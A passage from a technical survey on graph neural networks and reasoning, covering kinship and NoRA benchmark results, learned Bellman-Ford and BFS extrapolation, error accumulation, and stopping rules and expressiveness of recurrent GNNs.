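| R5 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| NCRL | 100 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Conditional theorem prover, best version | 99 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| Edge transformer | 99 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| LSTM | 98 | 95 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 78 |
| Graph attention network | 99 | 85 | 80 | 71 | 70 | 68 |
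| NBFNet | 83 | 68 | 58 | 53 | 50 | 53 |
| R-GCN | 97 | 82 | 60 | 52 | 50 | 45 |

NBFNet's low scores show that marking the source node does not ensure good performance. Its general message function can express the right compositions, but the functions it learns from short chains evidently do not extend to long ones.

Khalid and Schockaert also built tests from two systems of spatial and temporal relations. In these systems, as with the three events, one path often leaves several possibilities. R5 and NCRL cannot handle these tests because they rely on a single path. The Epistemic GNN with the minimum did best, and it was right 80% of the time on the hardest spatial problems, which had three paths of nine edges each.

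*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a network that likewise keeps a state for every pair of objects. The network evaluates a pair (a,b) using the legs (a,k) and (k,b) for every third object k, and passes on only yes-or-no comparisons of how many objects k meet learned conditions. Given the graphs, it correctly answered every CLUTRR question with five to ten facts and learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules. Given the text and a language model's help, it answered 64.6% correctly. Each repetition of the layer takes time proportional to the cube of the number of objects.

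### Questions that no path answers

CLUTRR requires only composing the relations along one path, and several of the successful designs can do nothing else. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark NoRA to test other kinds of inference. Suppose John is Mary's child, lives in Rome, and goes to school with Eve. The path from Mary through John to Rome does not establish where Mary lives, because grown children often live apart from their parents. NoRA's rules state that people with schoolmates are underage and that underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The inference depends on Eve, who is not on any path between Mary and Rome.

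NoRA has 284 rules, which the networks have to learn from examples. Several relations can hold between the same two people, such as "aunt" and "maternal aunt", and some facts are ambiguous, such as "Bob lives in Paris or Rome". Das and colleagues measure difficulty in four ways:

- *Depth* is the number of rule applications in the shortest derivation.
- *Width* is the number of different derivations needed to cover all readings of the ambiguous facts, including proofs that a reading is contradictory.
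- *Backtrack load* is the number of rule applications divided by the number of objects involved.
- *Off-path edge count* is the number of edges in the derivation that lie on no path between the two objects in question. It is 1 for Mary and Rome.

Composing a path takes one step fewer than the path has objects, so its backtrack load is below 1. In another example, Lola is Ram's parent and Ram goes to school with Irfan. Showing that Lola and Irfan live in the same place takes six steps for three people, a load of 2, because the derivation uses the school edge twice, once to show that Ram is underage and once to place Ram and Irfan together. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on how the rules are written. A single rule for the parents of schoolmates would reach the same conclusion in one step.

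Training questions had a depth of at most 6, a width of at most 5, a backtrack load of at most 1.5 and at most two off-path edges. Each test set exceeded one of these limits. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a network predicted exactly the right set of relations. The last two columns show results for networks trained separately without ambiguous facts.

| Model | As in training | Depth | Width | Backtrack load | Off-path | Backtrack load, unambiguous | Off-path, unambiguous |
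|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge transformer, one relation per pair | 88.5 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 24.5 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Edge transformer, relations averaged | 90.0 | 49.3 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Relation-aware transformer, relations averaged | 90.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 54.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Epistemic GNN, product | 52.0 | 60.4 | 49.1 | 15.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| NBFNet | 57.6 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 15.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
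| R-GCN | 34.7 | 67.2 | 28.3 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Das and colleagues left out R5 and NCRL, which can only follow paths, and conditional theorem provers, which are too slow for so many rules.

No network did well with three or more off-path edges. Exact matching overstates the failure, because a network that finds "aunt" but misses "maternal aunt" gets no credit. On a measure that gives partial credit, the edge transformer with averaged relations scored 0.50 out of 1 on the off-path questions.

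The columns with better results are also partly misleading. Deep questions in the sample tended to be easy in other respects. Among questions of similar width and backtrack load, the edge transformers' accuracy dropped from over 80% at depth 4 to between 20% and 60% at depth 6. Many ambiguous questions had shortcuts that made it possible to answer them without ruling out a reading. On the 390 wide questions without such a shortcut, the edge transformer scored 51%, compared with 81% on the rest.

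In a second version, NoRA 1.1, every test question is a combination of pieces from training questions, so a network that composed what it had learned could solve them all. Results on questions with off-path edges were still poor. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had all the rules in its prompt and was almost perfect on questions without off-path edges, but it solved none of the questions with three such edges and a depth of 7. Since o3 dates from 2025, this may not hold for current models.

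### The case for and against a bias towards composition

Khalid and Schockaert attribute their network's success to its restrictions, and their tests of modified versions support this. Average accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 99% to 36% when they dropped the requirement that states be distributions, and to 29% when they replaced the composition formula with a general learned function. The restrictions probably help because composing two relations always gives a mixture of the same n primitive relations. A state after nine steps is therefore the same kind of object as a state after two, and the compositions learned on short chains still apply to it.

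Das and colleagues, including Khalid and Schockaert, stress that a state describing only how Mary is related to John has no natural place for the fact that John is underage. They blame this close fit to path-based reasoning for the GNNs' weak results, even on questions like those in training.

The results support that explanation only in part. The edge transformer is not confined to paths, and it did much better on familiar questions. But both it and R-GCN failed on questions with more off-path edges. NBFNet can even represent the inference about Mary if messages can travel from Eve to John, because Eve is the kind of side attachment that Qiu and colleagues' theorem allows. The path assumption may well make such rules harder to learn, but dropping it is not enough.

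A bias can also suit questions that need off-path edges. Das and colleagues built a third dataset, HetioNet, about drugs, genes and diseases, in which a compound can treat a disease only if it relieves the disease and has no side effects. On the off-path questions, the Epistemic GNN with the minimum reached 77.2% and the better edge transformer 49.5%, presumably because the minimum suits conclusions that require several conditions to hold. However, HetioNet is much easier than NoRA, because it has only 55 rules and at most three possible relations between two objects of given types.

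## Learned graph search and running more rounds than in training

Several networks in the kinship tests became less accurate on longer chains, but we cannot tell from those tests whether the learned rules were wrong or small errors built up along the chain. Graph search is a cleaner test because the correct local update has a standard formula. Breadth-first search (BFS) starts at a source and in each round reaches the neighbours of all nodes reached so far, which is what the Reached rule does. Finding shortest paths in a graph with edge lengths needs only a slightly more complex update. If a network learns such an update on small graphs, we should be able to run it for more rounds on large ones.

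### The Bellman-Ford update as a layer

The Bellman-Ford algorithm, on which NBFNet is modelled, stores for each node v the length $d_v$ of the shortest path found so far. The source starts at 0 and every other node at a number larger than any path length. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, set its update beside a message-passing layer with minimum aggregation:

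$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u + w_{uv}\big), \qquad h_v \leftarrow f_{\mathrm{up}}\Big(\min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\mathrm{agg}}(h_u, w_{uv}),\ h_v\Big).$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between u and v, and N(v) includes v itself at distance 0, so a node never loses a short path it has already found. If $f_{\mathrm{agg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f_{\mathrm{up}}$ returns its first input, the layer is the Bellman-Ford update.

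Suppose a source s has an edge of length 5 to a and one of length 1 to b, and an edge of length 2 connects a and b. After one round, a has the value 5 and b has the value 1. After two rounds, the value of a drops to 3. A node's value can therefore change after the node is first reached, but it can only fall. The fact "there is a path from s to a of length at most 5" stays true when the algorithm finds a shorter path, so the algorithm still works like forward chaining.

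### Algorithmic alignment

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019), Xu, Li and colleagues introduced *algorithmic alignment* to explain why some architectures learn a task from fewer examples than others that can represent the same functions. Suppose a network consists of n trainable modules, and replacing them with the functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ makes the network carry out the algorithm. Let $C(f_i)$ be the number of examples that a module needs to learn $f_i$ to a given accuracy. The network aligns with the algorithm at level M if

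$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i) \le M.$$

A small M means that each module's function is easy to learn. For shortest paths, a GNN's modules need to learn only one addition and one comparison of neighbours, because the architecture already provides the loops over nodes and rounds. A plain network that receives the whole graph as one long input has to learn the loops as well.

Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment lowers the number of examples needed, under the simplifying assumption that the modules are trained one after another on correct intermediate values. They tested the idea on a game that amounts to a shortest-path problem with unknown costs. GNNs reached 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven, but did not generalise well with fewer than four. Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds here, and Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to a faster variant of the algorithm. Their GNNs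 added messages instead of taking the minimum, so they matched the formula less closely than the theory suggests. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) later worked out the general connection between GNNs and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from solutions to smaller subproblems.

The theorem covers new inputs of the kind seen in training, not larger ones. Nerem and colleagues proved a guarantee for Bellman-Ford that also covers larger graphs. In their simplest case, a one-layer network with five parameters trains on eight paths of one or two edges. If its error on all of them is below ε/20, its output on any graph is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct value, plus or minus ε. Eight paths are enough because the network can only switch between a few linear functions, and the examples determine the relevant one.

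For deeper networks, they added a penalty for each non-zero parameter. Getting the selected training graphs right requires a minimum number of non-zero parameters, and the Bellman-Ford solution uses exactly that many. A network whose total loss is close enough to the minimum must therefore implement Bellman-Ford. In practice, they used a smoother penalty on parameter size. They trained two-layer networks on two steps of the algorithm, then ran each network three times in a row to compute six steps. The table shows the average relative error.

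| Nodes | No penalty, 2 steps | No penalty, 6 steps | Penalty, 2 steps | Penalty, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Over two steps, the number of nodes made little difference to either network. When the networks were looped, the error of the one without the penalty grew three to five times.

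Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended the theory to other algorithms and replaced the penalty with one that gradient descent can minimise directly. Their networks' error stayed at about 0.003 as graphs grew from 64 to 1,024 nodes. However, the networks computed only two or three steps of Bellman-Ford at every graph size, so the test did not cover longer searches. The guarantees also do not cover layers that sum messages without normalising them, because these sums have no upper limit when nodes can have any number of neighbours. A small loss guarantees the result, but no theorem ensures that gradient descent will reach one.

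A network can also answer correctly by a method its designers did not intend. *MINAR* (2026) applied a technique for finding the parts of a network that produce an answer to a GNN trained on shortest paths and BFS together. The network derived its BFS answer from its shortest-path distances instead of learning BFS separately.

### Imitating an algorithm step by step

Training only on final answers does not constrain the intermediate steps. In 2020, Veličković and others instead trained GNNs to reproduce every step of an algorithm. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) describes the method for Bellman-Ford. Each round of the network corresponds to one pass of the algorithm's main loop, and the network learns to predict each node's current distance and its predecessor on the current best path. These intermediate values are called *hints*.

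The CLRS benchmark of 2022 made this approach standard. It provides inputs, hints and outputs for 30 algorithms. The training loss adds the error on the hints at every step to the error on the final output. Networks typically train on graphs of up to 16 nodes and are tested on larger ones.

The usual measure on such tests is the share of nodes labelled correctly, which can make results look better than they are. Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tackling GNARLy Problems* that a single wrong predecessor can break every path in a solution. If each node independently had a 0.99 probability of being right, only 53% of 64-node graphs would be entirely right. Schutz and colleagues cite a study in which hint-trained networks struggled to get more than half of the larger graphs entirely right.

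Other early work focused on the number of rounds. IterGNN (Tang and others, 2020) learns when to stop. It also uses only functions whose output doubles when the input doubles, which suits distances longer than any in training. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) cites recurrent GNNs by Grötschla, Mathys and others that extrapolated to paths of a thousand nodes or more. It also cites a 2024 model by Georgiev and others that computes an algorithm's output as an equilibrium. A learned update can therefore run for hundreds of rounds, at least on some graphs.

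### Right on every hint and wrong on deep graphs

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi asked whether a network that fits every hint in training will still work hundreds of hops from the source. They used the BFS task from SALSA-CLRS, a version of the benchmark for large sparse graphs. The hint for BFS is the set of nodes reached so far. Their training set had 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, and 99% were at most five hops deep.

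Each node in their network has a continuous hidden state, which a gated recurrent unit updates, and a yes-or-no mark for "reached". Once the network sets a mark, the program never removes it. In every round, each node also receives its number of neighbours, divided by 8, as an input. BFS does not need this number, but it is a common feature in graph learning.

They trained the network 23 times from different random starting weights. All 23 networks solved mazes with more than 400 hops. On "blobs", chains of up to 64 fully connected groups of 16 nodes, six of the 23 failed, although each of the six had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. These six were correct on the blobs for a number of rounds and then marked nodes the search had not yet reached. One was correct until round 16 and had marked all 1,024 nodes by round 17.

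A node more than t hops from the source cannot have received anything from it by round t, so something else must push the node over the threshold. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi traced this to the hidden state. When they reset it to zero every four rounds but kept the marks, five of the six networks became exact. They then varied the neighbour input, which had averaged 0.62 in training and never exceeded 1.88. Every node in the blobs has an input of at least 1.88. With the input of all nodes set to 1.6, one of the failing networks first marked a node too early after 48 rounds. This took 16 rounds at 1.9, four rounds at 2.5 and two rounds at 3.0.

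An unusually high input therefore moves the hidden state a little towards "reached" in every round. This drift could not show up in training, because almost every node had been reached after five rounds and few nodes had so many neighbours. In all six networks, rounds run under a normal input brought the error forward less than half as much as rounds under a high one, and in three of them hardly at all. If the state were simply counting rounds and triggering at a learned number, both kinds of round should have brought the error forward equally.

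The table shows how many of the 23 networks were perfect on the deepest blobs.

| Change | Perfect networks (of 23) |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Neighbour input held at 1.0 when the trained network runs | 23 |
| Training without the neighbour input | 23 |
| 200 dense graphs added to the training set | 23 |
| Hidden state reset every four rounds when the trained network runs | 22 |
| No gradient through the hidden state from one round to the next | 23 |
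| No neighbour input, but sums of neighbours' states instead of means | 8 |
| The same with sums, and no gradient between rounds | 13 |

Blocking the gradient between rounds seems to fix the problem in one row but clearly does not in the last. Even the difference between 17 and 23 could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons in the study. Sums cause trouble for much the same reason as the neighbour input, because they grow with the number of neighbours. Rescaling them fixed only some of the failures.

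This diagnosis does not explain every case. Two of the benchmark's own architectures, GIN and PGN, take no neighbour input and aggregate by maximum, yet four of the 17 trained GIN and PGN networks that fitted small graphs well also marked nodes too early. They started at nearly the same round on mazes as on blobs, and the cause is unknown. One of them failed from round 18 or 19 on 199 of the 200 graphs in the benchmark's deepest test set. Most of the other test sets are too shallow to reveal an error that starts so late. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore recommend testing on deep graphs, including dense ones, and checking whether any input or aggregate leaves the range seen in training. They tested only BFS, so it is unclear how common the problem is in other algorithms.

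### How errors accumulate

If an inference is correct only when every round is correct, and each round fails independently with probability $e$, an inference of $k$ rounds is correct with probability $(1-e)^k$.

| Error rate per round | Correct after 10 rounds | Correct after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

To be as reliable over 100 rounds as over 10, the update needs an error rate per round about one-tenth as high. The last two rows give 95% and 99.5% after five rounds, so a test that stops there can hardly distinguish them.

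Errors in continuous states follow a different formula. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, compare a learned update with the correct one. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the two sets of states after k rounds, with δ the distance at the start. Each round adds an error of at most ε, and the correct update multiplies existing distances by at most ρ, so $e_{k+1} \le \rho\, e_k + \varepsilon$. For ρ below 1, summing the series gives

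$$e_K \le \rho^K \delta + \frac{1-\rho^K}{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon .$$

With δ = 0, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, the bound is 0.065 after 10 rounds and 0.1 after 100. It never exceeds 0.1, because at that level each round shrinks the existing error by at least as much as it adds.

When ρ < 1, signals from distant nodes also fade, as in the original GNN, but Bellman-Ford must preserve them. Taking a minimum and adding a fixed length never increases the largest error at any node, but may not reduce it, so ρ = 1. The same recursion then gives $e_K \le \delta + K\varepsilon$, and this bound is 0.1 after 10 rounds and 1 after 100. An update that must carry information over long distances therefore doesn't automatically shrink its own errors.

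### Fixed, looped and steered networks

Wang and colleagues used this analysis to compare ways of applying a GNN trained on small graphs to large ones. The networks ran either for as many rounds as in training (*fixed*) or for more (*looped*), with or without fine-tuning on medium-sized graphs. Their proposed method, Loop-Freeze-Steer, freezes the trained layer and adds a small controller that adjusts the node states between rounds. It trains only the controller and the readout on the medium-sized graphs.

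Fine-tuning cannot give a network with a fixed number of message-passing rounds information from nodes more than that many hops away. Suppose each node on a ring holds an independent random number and must predict the sum of all numbers up to 20 hops away, scaled to have variance 1. After five rounds, a node has received information about only 11 of the 41 numbers, so the mean squared error is at least 30/41, or about 0.73, whatever the parameters.

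Looping removes this barrier, but whether it helped depended on the training loss. In the synthetic tests, the target was computed by repeatedly averaging over neighbours and mixing in each node's input. In most tasks, the number of these steps grew with the graph. The networks trained on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and were tested on graphs of 1,000 to 20,000. When the loss compared the output of every round with the final answer, the best number of rounds on large graphs stayed at the training depth, and further rounds increased the error. With a loss that compared round k with the result of k steps of the true process, the best number of rounds grew with the graph. In the hardest task, however, it levelled off at about 2.5 times the training depth, although the true process took up to 50 steps. Each further round added a small error and less and less new information.

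With this step-by-step training, fine-tuning the whole looped network always beat steering. Steering did better mainly when training had used only final answers, distant nodes mattered, and the test graphs were at least ten times larger than the adaptation graphs. In those cases, it reduced the error by up to 22%. It was also much more robust when the adaptation graphs differed in structure from the test graphs.

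Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on chip placement, where the task is to predict the position of each circuit cell. They report the root mean squared error.

| Network | Parameters trained in adaptation | Largest synthetic designs | Real designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, fine-tuned | 5.85 million | 7.54 | 6.78 |
| Looped, fine-tuned | 5.85 million | 5.30 | 6.01 |
| Looped, frozen and steered | 0.17 million | 5.61 | 6.24 |

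Steering comes close to fine-tuning while training 3% as many parameters. But both looped networks applied the layer only twice in the chip experiments, so those results provide little evidence about runs with many rounds.

### Trained on five hops, tested on twelve

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, directly measured how far a learned search reaches. The task is to decide whether a directed path leads from one node to another, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network is a transformer that applies the same block once per round. A mask restricts each node's attention to its neighbours in the graph, so information crosses at most one edge per round, as in message passing. Chen trained the network on paths of one to five hops, using five to eight rounds.

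The network's accuracy was necessarily at chance when it ran fewer rounds than there were hops. With at least as many rounds as hops, its accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect up to eight hops, three more than in training. At ten hops, accuracy fell to chance, even with up to 20 rounds. A GNN with a fixed number of layers was at chance beyond five hops.

A lack of rounds therefore cannot explain the failure at ten hops. The learned vectors that encode the round number were untrained for the later rounds, but they cannot explain it either, since replacing them changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Increasing the length of the network's states from 128 to 256 raised average accuracy at ten hops to 84%, and with length 384 accuracy was between 88% and 100% in all five runs. No network solved twelve hops. It is unclear why the learned update has such a limit at all, since the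 correct update is the same at every distance.

Chen also found that applying a loss after every round, instead of only after the last, made the network worse. Even at a weight of 10%, this extra loss reduced the medium-sized network's accuracy at ten hops from 84% to chance. The same network scored 69% on twelve-hop questions after a single round, when no information about the path could have arrived. It must have used a statistical cue, which Chen suggests was the density of the graph or the number of edges at the starting node.

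This is compatible with the success of step-by-step training in the study by Wang and colleagues, because the two losses use different targets. Chen's extra loss trains the network to give the final answer in round 1, which rewards guessing, whereas a loss based on the true process trains it to produce only what one round can establish. When Wang and colleagues trained every round towards the final answer, their networks did not benefit from extra rounds either. Palm and colleagues successfully trained every round towards the final answer for Sudoku, but their test grids were no larger than those in training.

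The experiments suggest that extra rounds give a network access to distant facts, but that it can use them only if its update is accurate and stable. High accuracy at the number of rounds used in training is weak evidence that the update is both.

### Discrete and self-correcting states

Rounding the states can make an update more stable. Suppose a network passes a mark along a path with weight 0.98 instead of 1, and the readout counts values above 0.5 as marked. The value is 0.82 after 10 rounds, falls below 0.5 in round 35, and is 0.13 after 100. If the network rounds every state to 0 or 1 after each round, 0.98 becomes 1 again and the mark can travel any distance. But rounding only removes errors smaller than 0.5. A larger error becomes a wrong fact, and the table of error rates applies again, with e as the chance of crossing the threshold.

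A wrong fact does more harm if later rounds can't correct it. In BFS, a missed mark does little harm because the marked neighbour sends its message again in the next round. If each step fails with probability 1%, a search along a path of 100 edges takes 101 rounds on average. A false mark does much more harm because it stays and spreads. Suppose 1,000 nodes are still unreached and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being falsely marked in each round. The probability of at least one false mark is then 63% within 10 rounds and almost 100% within 100.

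If the update can also withdraw wrong facts, the share of wrong states levels off. For example, if a correct state becomes wrong with probability 1% per round and a wrong one recovers with probability 20%, the share is 4.3% after 10 rounds and approaches 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%, as the rounds continue.

The premature marks in BFS show that making part of the state discrete is not enough. The marks were discrete and permanent, but the network also carried a continuous hidden state, which drifted. A version trained with no hidden state between rounds was perfect in all 23 runs on the deepest blobs and on the mazes tested. But with the neighbour input still present, it got only 69% of nodes right on random graphs of 800 nodes.

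Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, went further with insertion sort, which moves one number at a time to its place. They first found that the standard CLRS network made little use of the hints. After four steps, its states contained the sorted order for 32 of 64 sequences, while the real algorithm needed at least 14 steps for each. In their own network, each element holds its number and a discrete role in the algorithm, such as "being inserted". The network returns to these discrete roles after every step and handles the movement of numbers separately.

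The network was trained only on sequences of length 16, but it correctly sorted every test sequence of length 64 and 128. However, much of the algorithm was built in, and training also had to provide the overall state of the algorithm's inner loop. Without that signal, the same discrete design failed even at length 16.

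## When a recurrent network may stop, and what it can then compute

Even a perfectly accurate update doesn't determine when to stop and read the answer. A forward-chaining program can decide this easily because it holds the whole set of facts, but a node in a message-passing network has only its own state and its neighbours' messages. Until the mark reaches node e of the five-node path, nothing in e's state or incoming messages distinguishes it from a node that no mark will ever reach.

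No network can compute reachability if each node has to finalise its answer from its own messages alone, whatever update it uses. Take a directed ring of unmarked nodes, where the right answer is "unreached", and suppose that a node fixes this answer in round k. Now take a long directed path whose only mark lies k + 1 edges before some node v. During the first k rounds, v receives the same messages as the node on the ring, because nothing has arrived from the mark yet. So v also fixes the answer "unreached" in round k, which is wrong because the path connects the mark to v. The argument holds for every k and all parameters.

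If every node received the number of nodes n as an input, it could stop after n rounds, since a shortest path has at most n − 1 edges. But message passing cannot determine n. Pflueger and colleagues point out that the nodes of a ring of n and those of a ring of n + 1 remain in identical states, however many rounds are run. A stopping rule therefore has to add something that the messages do not contain.

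### Five stopping rules

The theoretical literature uses five main rules, which the path network can illustrate.

- *Stable output.* A node's answer is the classification that it keeps from some round on. Node e outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, so its answer is 1. No finite run can confirm that an output will never change again.
- *Stable state.* All node states must settle, not just the outputs. If one round leaves every state exactly as it was, all later rounds will too, so a program that compares the whole graph can stop. States that only approach a limit never produce such a round.
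- *A count based on graph size.* The number of rounds is a chosen function of n. For reachability, n rounds are enough.
- *A halting signal at every node.* A function of each node's state gives 0 or 1, and the run ends in the first round in which all nodes give 1. On the path, a node can signal 1 if its state did not change in the last round. In each of the first four rounds one node changes and so keeps the run going, and round 5 ends it.
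- *An accepting state.* A node counts as true once it has entered one of certain states, whatever happens later. This settles positive answers at once, but a negative answer is never final.

The halting signal avoids the problem of the ring and the path because it combines information from all nodes, even if only as a single yes or no.

### Least and greatest fixpoints

Researchers use the modal μ-calculus, a logic for properties of nodes, to compare what networks can compute under these rules. The formula ◇φ holds at a node if some outgoing edge leads to a node where φ holds. The formula □φ holds if every outgoing edge leads to such a node, so it is always true at a node without outgoing edges. Two operators express recursion: μX gives the least fixpoint of a formula, and νY gives the greatest. To compute the least fixpoint on a finite graph, start with the empty set and apply the formula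 repeatedly until the set stops changing. For the greatest fixpoint, start with the set of all nodes instead.

Suppose that node e on the path a → b → c → d → e is dangerous, and that f and g point at each other without any link to the path. "A dangerous node is reachable" is a least fixpoint, and "always safe" is a greatest one:

$$\mu X.\,(\mathit{Danger} \lor \Diamond X), \qquad \nu Y.\,(\lnot \mathit{Danger} \land \Box Y).$$

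| Round | Danger reachable from | Still counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | a, b, c, d, e, f, g |
| 1 | e | a, b, c, d, f, g |
| 2 | d, e | a, b, c, f, g |
| 3 | c, d, e | a, b, f, g |
| 4 | b, c, d, e | a, f, g |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | f, g |

Round 6 changes nothing. The two columns are complements in every round because the negation of a least fixpoint is a greatest fixpoint. If the safety formula started from the empty set, it would never add f or g, since each is safe only if the other is.

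The graded μ-calculus extends the μ-calculus with a counting operator, "at least k neighbours satisfy φ". It suits networks with sum aggregation, which can count neighbours.

### Stable output and graph size

Pflueger and colleagues compared fixed depth, stable output and a count based on graph size. They allowed any aggregation and update functions whatsoever, and messages could travel along edges in both directions. Colour refinement then describes exactly what each kind of network can compute:

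| Network | Must give two nodes the same answer if |
|---|---|
| L layers | they have the same colour after L rounds |
| Stable output | they have the same colour after every number of rounds |
| Count based on graph size | the same, and their graphs have equally many nodes |

If a property meets the condition in its row, some network computes it. These conditions form a strict hierarchy, because reachability needs more than a fixed number of layers, and deciding whether a graph has at most n nodes requires the graph size.

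One of their examples for stable output computes a greatest fixpoint. To find the nodes that lie between directed cycles, the network marks every node, then repeatedly removes the mark from any node that does not have both a marked predecessor and a marked successor. The nodes that keep their marks are the answer.

The general proof uses a much less natural network. Its states record the complete colour of each node, and the final classification looks up the right answer for that colour. This lookup may be a function that no program can compute, so Rosenbluth and Grohe (2026), in *Repetition Makes Perfect*, regard the result only as an upper bound for realistic networks. Pflueger and colleagues also show that, among the properties definable in a certain local fixpoint logic, stable-output networks compute exactly those that a formula with graded modal operators and least fixpoints can express.

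### Accepting states with real numbers and with floats

Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024) studied networks with accepting states. According to the summary by Bollen and colleagues, the version with real numbers and arbitrary functions computes exactly the properties that a countably infinite "or" of graded modal formulas can express. Reachability can be expressed this way, because a marked node is reachable if it is zero steps away, or one, or two, and so on. The property "no marked node is reachable" cannot, because a network computing it would have to make a node on an unmarked ring accept in some round k. By the ring-and-path argument, there is then another graph where a node also accepts in round k but should not.

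The more realistic version gives each network a fixed, finite set of floating-point numbers, sum aggregation and a truncated ReLU, which caps values at both ends. Its expressive power matches that of a logic whose rules repeatedly apply graded modal formulas. This logic can express, for example, the centre-point property, which holds at a node if all paths from it reach a dead end after the same number of steps. In round 0, only dead ends have the value 1. In each later round, a node gets 1 if it has a neighbour and all its neighbours had 1 in the previous round. A node whose paths all end after exactly three steps has the value 1 only in round 3, so this approach relies on a single visit to an accepting state being enough.

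The graded μ-calculus cannot express the centre-point property, and accepting states cannot handle nested fixpoints, so neither formalism can express everything the other can. Among properties definable in monadic second-order logic (MSO), which can quantify over sets of nodes, networks with exact real numbers compute the same ones as networks with floating-point numbers.

### Using a fixpoint before it is complete

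Nested fixpoints are difficult because one computation relies on the result of another that may still be running. The same difficulty arises with negation in rules. Take the five-node path with Reached(a), let d and e be able to phone each other, and use these rules:

*Reached(x) and Edge(x,y) give Reached(y).*

*Not Reached(x) gives Warned(x).*

*Warned(x) and Phone(x,y) give Warned(y).*

All five nodes are reachable, so no node should receive a warning. Suppose a network applies all three rules at once and recomputes every Warned value in each round. In round 1, b, c, d and e all count as warned because the mark has not reached them. The false warnings at b and c disappear soon after the mark arrives, but those at d and e never do. When Reached is complete, the neighbours d and e are both still warned, and each keeps the other's Warned value at 1 forever.

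Without the phone rule, Warned would be one minus Reached, and it would become correct one round after Reached settled. Negation causes a problem only when another recursion builds on it, because that recursion can preserve a conclusion after the grounds for it have disappeared. For this reason, Datalog systems with negation commonly evaluate programs in layers. Here, they would run the Reached rules to their fixpoint before using the absence of a Reached fact.

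In the μ-calculus, "not reached" is a greatest fixpoint and "warned" is a least fixpoint defined using it. A network that evaluates such formulas needs some signal that the inner fixpoint is complete.

### Halting networks and the graded μ-calculus

Bollen and colleagues proved that recurrent GNNs with a halting signal at every node can evaluate every formula of the graded μ-calculus. For each formula, there is such a GNN that halts on every finite graph and gives the right answer at every node. It uses sum aggregation and an ordinary ReLU network as its update, and does not receive the graph size. The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the graph.

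The network evaluates the formula with a trial number k, which starts at 1. It runs every fixpoint for exactly k steps. An inner fixpoint that depends on an outer one restarts at each step of the outer one. The result is *stable* at a node if the k-th step of each fixpoint changed nothing there, including at every step of the enclosing fixpoints. If the result is stable at all nodes, the network halts. Otherwise, it starts again with k + 1.

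In the danger example, the trial with k = 1 is unstable at e, which has just entered the set. The next four trials are unstable at d, c, b and a in turn, and the trial with k = 6 is stable at every node. The six trials apply the formula 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 times, while plain iteration would apply it six times. Restarting is wasteful for a single fixpoint, but it gives a uniform test for nested ones. Bollen and colleagues prove that a stable result is always correct and that stability is certain once k exceeds the number of nodes. The example is stable at k = 6, although its graph has seven nodes.

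The nodes stay synchronized because they all run the same counters from the same initial values. A ReLU network computes a continuous function and cannot reset a counter of arbitrary size to zero in one step. The construction therefore lowers the counter by one each round and suspends the rest of the computation until the counter reaches zero.

Halting networks can compute more than the theorem guarantees. A single layer can test whether a node has more neighbours with property U1 than with U2, which no formula of the graded μ-calculus can express. Bollen and colleagues expect halting networks and the graded μ-calculus to be equally expressive on properties definable in monadic second-order logic (MSO), but Bonet notes that the result needed to prove this for finite graphs with counting is still open.

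### Replacing the halting signal

A network whose states must all settle, as in the original GNN, has no signal for all nodes to stop in the same round. Nodes may meet their own halting conditions at different times, so one may still be computing after its neighbour has stopped. *On Halting vs Converging in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (Bollen and Vansummeren, 2026) solves this for undirected graphs with a "traffic-light" protocol that neighbouring nodes use to coordinate their progress.

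They show that, on undirected graphs, converging networks compute the same properties as halting networks that treat alike any nodes colour refinement cannot distinguish. Networks with stable output can compute at least as much. Converging networks can therefore express the whole graded μ-calculus on undirected graphs, again with only sums and ReLU. Bonet adds that the simulation fails on directed graphs and relies on counters that grow with the graph.

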